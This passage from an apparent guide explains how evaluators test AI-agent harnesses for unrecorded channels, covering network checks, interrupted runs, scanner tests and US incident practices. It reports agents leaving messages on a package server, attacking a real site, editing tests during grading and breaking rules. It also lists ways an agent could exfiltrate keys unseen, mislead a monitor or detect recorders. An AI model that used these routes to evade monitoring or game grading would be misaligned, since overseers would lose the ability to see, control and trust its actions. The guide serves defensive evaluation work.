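| "The agent does not steal keys." | A reason that holds outside the test, such as a barrier that makes theft impossible, since no number of clean runs is enough |

Most transcript searches can support the second wording, and supporting the third takes a few days of extra work. The fourth is the weakest wording that gives a company a number it can use in a release decision, and the evaluator should state the conditions in the same sentence as the number. If the agent had a channel that nobody recorded, the evaluator should name it: "We kept no record of network traffic from background processes, so this test cannot show whether the agent sent keys out that way."

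## How to test a harness for gaps

An evaluator can find unrecorded channels most directly by performing a known, harmless action in every channel and checking whether the records contain it. A full check also covers the network, interrupted runs, the tools that read the logs and the tasks themselves.

### List the claims and their channels

The evaluator first lists the claims that the evaluation is meant to support, then lists the channels that could make each claim false. For example, the claim "The agent repaired the function" depends on the repository and the grader. The claim "The agent sent no access keys out of the sandbox" depends on the agent's commands, any programs those commands leave running, every network route and any tools the model's provider runs.

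The list should include services inside the evaluator's own network, since OpenAI's agents used an internal package server as a message board. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends mapping the routes by which an agent could communicate without authorisation or keep access to a system. It singles out routes for copying a model's weights and for running a model unmonitored.

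The harness's documentation gives a first idea of what to expect in each channel. For Inspect, the default log looks like this:

| Channel | What Inspect writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The arguments, the result and a count of any bytes cut | The text that was cut |
| Files | Commands sent to the sandbox, with exit codes and up to 100 lines of output | Changes that a command makes without mentioning them |
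| Background processes | The command that starts one | Whatever it does after the call returns |
| Outbound requests | Calls to the model, and commands that request a connection | The connection itself |
| Actions after the final answer | The score | Anything that a leftover program does |

Documentation describes how the software should behave, so the evaluator still has to test it.

### Run a scripted agent

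A scripted agent is a program that takes the model's place in the harness and carries out a fixed list of actions. The evaluator wrote the list, so any listed action missing from the records shows a gap in the logging. Inspect once had a fault that let agent commands bypass transcript recording. A scripted agent that sent a numbered command by every available route could have exposed it.

The evaluator needs separate proof that each action happened. The script can write a numbered receipt to a disk that the harness does not record, and the evaluator can check the receiving server's log for network requests. If an action leaves no receipt, it probably failed, and the evaluator should repeat it instead of counting it as a gap.

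The scripted actions should include awkward cases. Khare suggests a test session that includes a failed command, a retry, a blocked action and a redacted field. A command with long output is also useful. If it prints a marker and then 12 megabytes of text, Inspect's default limit removes the marker, and the evaluator can check whether the log shows that something is missing. Comparing the logged arguments, exit codes and times with the script also tests the record's integrity.

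A scripted agent cannot test tools that run on the model provider's machines, because only a real model can call them. The evaluator can instead tell a real model to fetch a page from a server the evaluator owns, and the evaluator can then look for the request in the records.

### Check the network from inside the sandbox

A prompt may wrongly tell the agent that it has no internet access, as happened in Anthropic's tests. According to a column in SC Media, the same thing happened in an OpenAI test, where a fictional target's name matched a real domain and the model attacked the real site. The evaluator can test for access by building a sandbox from the same configuration as the real runs and trying to reach their own outside server from inside it.

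One failed web request does not prove that a sandbox is isolated, so the evaluator should try the server's name and its numeric address, several ports, both IPv4 and IPv6, and every internal server that could pass a request on. Name lookups need a separate test because they can carry data out even if no connection follows. For example, looking up "key123.example.org" can send "key123" to whoever runs the name server for example.org. The evaluator should also make the same attempts from an ordinary machine, since any sandbox looks isolated if the receiving server is switched off.

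If the task involves fictional companies, the evaluator should look up their names on the public internet and rename any that match a real site. The sandbox may also block access that the agent was told it would have. An agent could then fail because it can't download a tool, and its score would understate its ability.

### Interrupt runs and measure the loss

In this test, the scripted agent makes one numbered call per second, and the evaluator kills the evaluation process at a random moment. If the harness saves its log once a minute, the log will be missing up to 60 calls, or about 30 on average. The evaluator should use as many simultaneous runs as the real evaluation will, because Inspect saves finished attempts less often when more of them run at once.

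The same test should cover a container restart, a full disk and a lost connection to the log store. Container resets were one reason for the missing activity in the Hugging Face investigation. For each failure, the evaluator checks how many calls are missing and whether the log marks the break. A log that stops at call 560 without a warning is more dangerous than one that loses more calls but records the interruption, because a reviewer may mistake the unmarked log for a record of the complete run.

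The evaluator should also stop the recorder without stopping the scripted agent. The US practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If the agent is still working several minutes after the recorder stopped, the harness either has no such policy or doesn't enforce it.

### Reconcile independent counts

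Two systems often count the same events for different reasons. For example, the model's provider counts calls to bill for them, and the harness counts them in its log. Suppose the provider bills 10,240 calls and the log contains 10,000. Retries after network errors explain 190 of the 240 extra calls. The other 50 may come from a program in the sandbox that found the evaluator's access key and used it to query the model directly. That would be the kind of unmonitored model use that the US agencies warn about.

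Matching totals are weak evidence of a complete log, because a log that lost 50 calls and duplicated 50 others would also have the right total. The evaluator should match the identifiers of individual calls where the provider supplies them. The counts must also be measured rather than estimated. When a provider does not report how many tokens a call used, Khare's recorder estimates the number from the length of the text, and he warns that the resulting cost can be wrong by 30 to 50%, which is too inaccurate to reveal a gap of 2%.

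The evaluator can compare the commands that reached the container with those in the transcript, allowing for commands that Inspect retried after a timeout. It may be most useful to compare the runs launched with the runs searched, which could have exposed the runs that Anthropic's first review left out.

### Plant cases for the scanner

A complete record is of little use if the scanner that reads it misses the behaviour. The evaluator can test the scanner by inserting known cases into finished transcripts and counting how many it flags, but this doesn't test whether the harness records the behaviour in the first place. To test both recording and detection, the evaluator needs the scripted agent to perform the behaviour during a run.

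The planted cases should vary in their position in the transcript and in their wording, which defeated the first refusal scanner Dubois and colleagues built. Some cases should include text designed to mislead the scanner, such as a comment that a reviewer has already approved the action. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a law firm's summary, the US practices advise operators to treat a model's output as possibly containing attacks on the monitor. They also recommend that people verify key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them.

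Evaluators can use existing software for this, such as Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for analysing transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* mentions that CAISI helped shape the framework's features. Evaluators still have to supply the planted cases and decide what counts as a detection.

### Solve each task by the intended route

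In several of AISI's runs in July, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but it notes that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. It is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

A person or script should complete each task with the same tools, permissions, network access and time limit as the agent. A solution that works only on the designer's machine, or relies on a password the prompt omits, does not count. Someone who has not seen the solution should read the exact prompt the harness sends, because the designer may fill in missing information without noticing. The evaluator can run an agent that does nothing at the same time to check the grader.

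If the logs show an agent breaking the rules on a task that the evaluator has solved legitimately, the evaluator can rule out an impossible task as the explanation.

### An example with twenty planted events

A hypothetical harness keeps a transcript, logs traffic at a network gateway, and compares copies of the container's disk taken at the start of the run and when the agent gives its final answer. The evaluator plants four events in each of five channels and confirms that all 20 happened.

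| Channel | Recorded | What the harness missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| Files | 4 of 4 | Nothing |
| Background processes | 1 of 4 | A file read, a second program and an open local port, all after the tool call had returned |
| Outbound requests | 2 of 4 | A name lookup, and a connection to a numeric address that bypassed the gateway |
| Actions after the final answer | 0 of 4 | A file read, an edit to the code, an edit to the tests during grading, and a file written at shutdown |

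The harness recorded 11 of the 20 planted events, or 55%. That figure is almost meaningless because it depends on how many events the evaluator chose to plant in each channel. Another evaluator might have planted seven tool calls, seven file changes, four background actions, two outbound requests and nothing after the final answer. At the same recording rate for each channel as before, the harness would have recorded 16 of the 20, or 80%.

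The results for each channel are more useful because they show which claims the evaluator can make. The tool-call result supports claims about the commands the agent issued. The file result supports the claim that the agent made no lasting changes to files before its final answer, but not the claim that it read no files, because all four planted events were lasting changes.

The evaluator can report that no suspicious request went through the gateway, but not that the agent contacted nobody. The name lookup and the direct connection both reached the evaluator's outside server, so the harness has a containment problem as well as a logging problem. The evaluator also can't claim that the agent sent out no access keys, because a background program could have read the keys and sent them by either route.

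The last row also casts doubt on the score, because a leftover program was able to edit the tests while the grader ran them. A pass might not show that the agent repaired the code. The evaluator can fix this by stopping every process at the final answer and grading a copy of the disk in a fresh container, which also removes the need to record most late actions. The other fixes are a recorder on the host for processes and file reads, a block on direct connections, and a log of name lookups.

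After the repairs, the evaluator should repeat the 20 events and add new ones, because a repair may work only for the event that prompted it. Four different events reveal more about a channel than one event repeated four times, since a software fault often gives the same result every time. Repetition helps find losses that occur at random when the system is busy. If the evaluator runs 60 independent repetitions under full load and the harness records them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the harness loses fewer than about 5% of such events.

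### Keep what a later review will need

If a fault is discovered months after a run, the evaluator needs to know which runs it affected, and repeating them may not help. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a NIST workshop in May found that AI incidents are hard to reproduce because a system may behave differently under similar conditions.

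The SC Media column recommends a dated record for every run that contains the harness version, the network policy in effect, the list of targets, the model and safeguard settings, and an identifier for the stored evidence. The policy "in effect" is the one the machine actually applied, which may differ from the one in the contract. A fuller list would be:

| What to keep | What it tells a later reviewer |
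|---|---|
| Versions of the model, scaffold, harness, task and grader | Whether a newly discovered fault affected the run |
| The network policy in effect, and the results of the check from inside the sandbox | Whether the agent could reach the internet |
| The exact prompt and list of targets | Which actions were within scope |
| Raw logs, including rejected tool calls | What the agent tried to do, and what the first search did not look for |
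| Clock readings from every machine | Which event came first |
| Planted-event results for that version | Which claims of absence the logs can support |

Small differences between clocks can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the gateway's clock is 90 seconds fast. A connection made at 14:05:00 appears in its log at 14:06:30, so a reviewer might blame it on a command that the agent issued at 14:06:00. If the harness records the difference between the clocks at the start and end of every run, the reviewer can correct the times.

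How long to keep the logs depends on how long faults take to surface. US federal agencies must keep security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, according to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*. The rule doesn't cover evaluation logs, but it is a useful comparison. Anthropic found its January incident after about seven months. Under a similar rule, the evidence could have been in slower storage by then, but it would still have existed.

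Companies that pay for tests also have an interest in these records. The SC Media column proposes contracts that let a customer ask whether its past runs used a configuration later found to be faulty, even if the fault was discovered in another customer's test. The proposal is reasonable because, according to Irregular, the public disclosures about its tests all traced back to the same problem in one scenario.

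### The US practices of October 2026

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting on 16 October 2026. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence", which appears in the title, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

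NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's task limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. If an evaluator discovers that an agent was online during a test meant to be offline, that may count as a near-miss, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

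An action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, for instance through text planted on a web page. To classify an incident, an evaluator therefore needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. If the log omits the middle of a web page, the evaluator might be unable to tell whether the agent left its task on its own or followed an attacker's instructions.

Several of the agencies' recommendations match steps in the procedure. For preparation, they recommend clear instructions about scope, new infrastructure for each run, and a strict list of permitted network addresses with a monitored gateway. They tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They also recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before deployment, but that AI systems do so only where actions outside the scope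 could not harm critical systems.

Operators should monitor the model, harness, host and network, according to National Law Review. They should keep the monitors and logs out of the agent's reach and test the monitors by attacking them. They should also place canaries, which are decoys, such as a fake access key, that raise an alarm when used. Canaries can detect an agent that has left its intended boundaries by an unmonitored route.

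After an incident, operators should preserve whatever rejected tool calls, sandbox logs and network logs the investigation requires, and keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs. Before restarting, they should confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the improved controls would have caught the incident. One way to check the controls is to replay the agent's actions, which is effectively a planted-event test using a real case.

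An evaluator should both attack the monitor and plant ordinary events for it to record. Attacks test whether a working monitor can be defeated, while planted events can reveal a channel that the monitor never covered. Planting events takes less effort than attacking.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the monitoring practice for leaving out identity systems and access tokens, which record which account acted and what it had permission to do. An agent that uses a valid token on an outside service may leave its clearest trace in that service's log, which the agent doesn't write. The columnist has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the case of OpenAI's shared package-server credential supports the point. Evaluators can test this channel by giving the scripted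 agent its own token, having it use the token on a service they control, and checking whether their records show the use.

The National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents and could then update its general guide to managing logs.

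### Costs

The amount of storage a log needs depends heavily on its design. Suppose an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, for a total of a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes of text. If the recorder saves the whole conversation again at every step, it stores about 250 million tokens, or 1 gigabyte. Over 1,000 runs, that is 1 terabyte instead of 4 gigabytes. Saving each message once and referring to it later avoids most of this duplication. Disk copies and records of file access can be much larger than transcripts, so an evaluator may decide to keep them in full for a shorter time and store only the changes after that.

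Fuller logs also contain more secrets, which may include access keys, personal data and details of a developer's unreleased model. National Law Review advises companies to work out how to keep evidence while meeting their privacy obligations before an incident happens. Keeping a complete copy under strict access controls and giving reviewers a redacted version protects the secrets without destroying the evidence. The redacted version should mark each removal so that reviewers do not mistake it for a gap in the recording.

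Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* raises the objection that protected logs and careful reporting could be too expensive for smaller research teams, and suggests shared facilities and common templates. A small team that can't afford a recorder on every host can still run 20 scripted actions and check the network from inside the sandbox, since these steps need little equipment. It would then know which claims to leave out of its report.

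Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. AISI gave its agents open internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and an agent that can't download its usual tools may score lower. AISI is now building finer network controls to try to preserve this realism. An evaluator who needs open access can allow more traffic and record it more fully, but recording alone won't protect people outside the test.

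An agent may also notice the instruments, for example by recognising a decoy key as bait or measuring the delay that a recorder causes. Planted-event tests don't add to this problem if the evaluator runs them separately with a scripted agent, since the real agent never sees the planted events. To test whether the recorder is detectable, the evaluator can let a model explore a series of sandboxes, randomly choosing whether each one has the recorder, and ask the model to guess which do. In 40 trials, a model that guesses blindly would get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time. A score that high would suggest that the model can detect the recorder, but a lower score wouldn't rule that out.

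### Channels that nobody foresaw

Planted events, like planted cases for a scanner, cover only what somebody has thought of. An evaluator who did not know that agents could leave messages in folder names on a package server would not have planted one there.

Outsiders may think of channels that the harness's builders overlooked. An evaluator can ask people who have not seen the list of recorders to try to cause an effect that leaves no record, and reward those who succeed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. AI systems can also search for such gaps, within the limits that the US agencies recommend.

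Some reconciliation tests don't require the evaluator to predict the channel. If all traffic from a sandbox leaves through one network interface, that interface's byte counter counts all of it. If the counter shows 61 megabytes of outgoing traffic and the known connections account for 58, the evaluator can investigate the other 3 without having guessed how they were sent. But small differences are normal, so the test would miss something as small as an access key. The counter also misses anything sent by a tool that runs on the model provider's machines.

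Blocking is more reliable where the task allows it. If a sandbox permits only the connections the task needs, an unforeseen route usually fails even if no one has planted an event in it. The permitted servers can still carry unexpected messages, as OpenAI's package server did, so the evaluator should limit what each server accepts and keep its logs.
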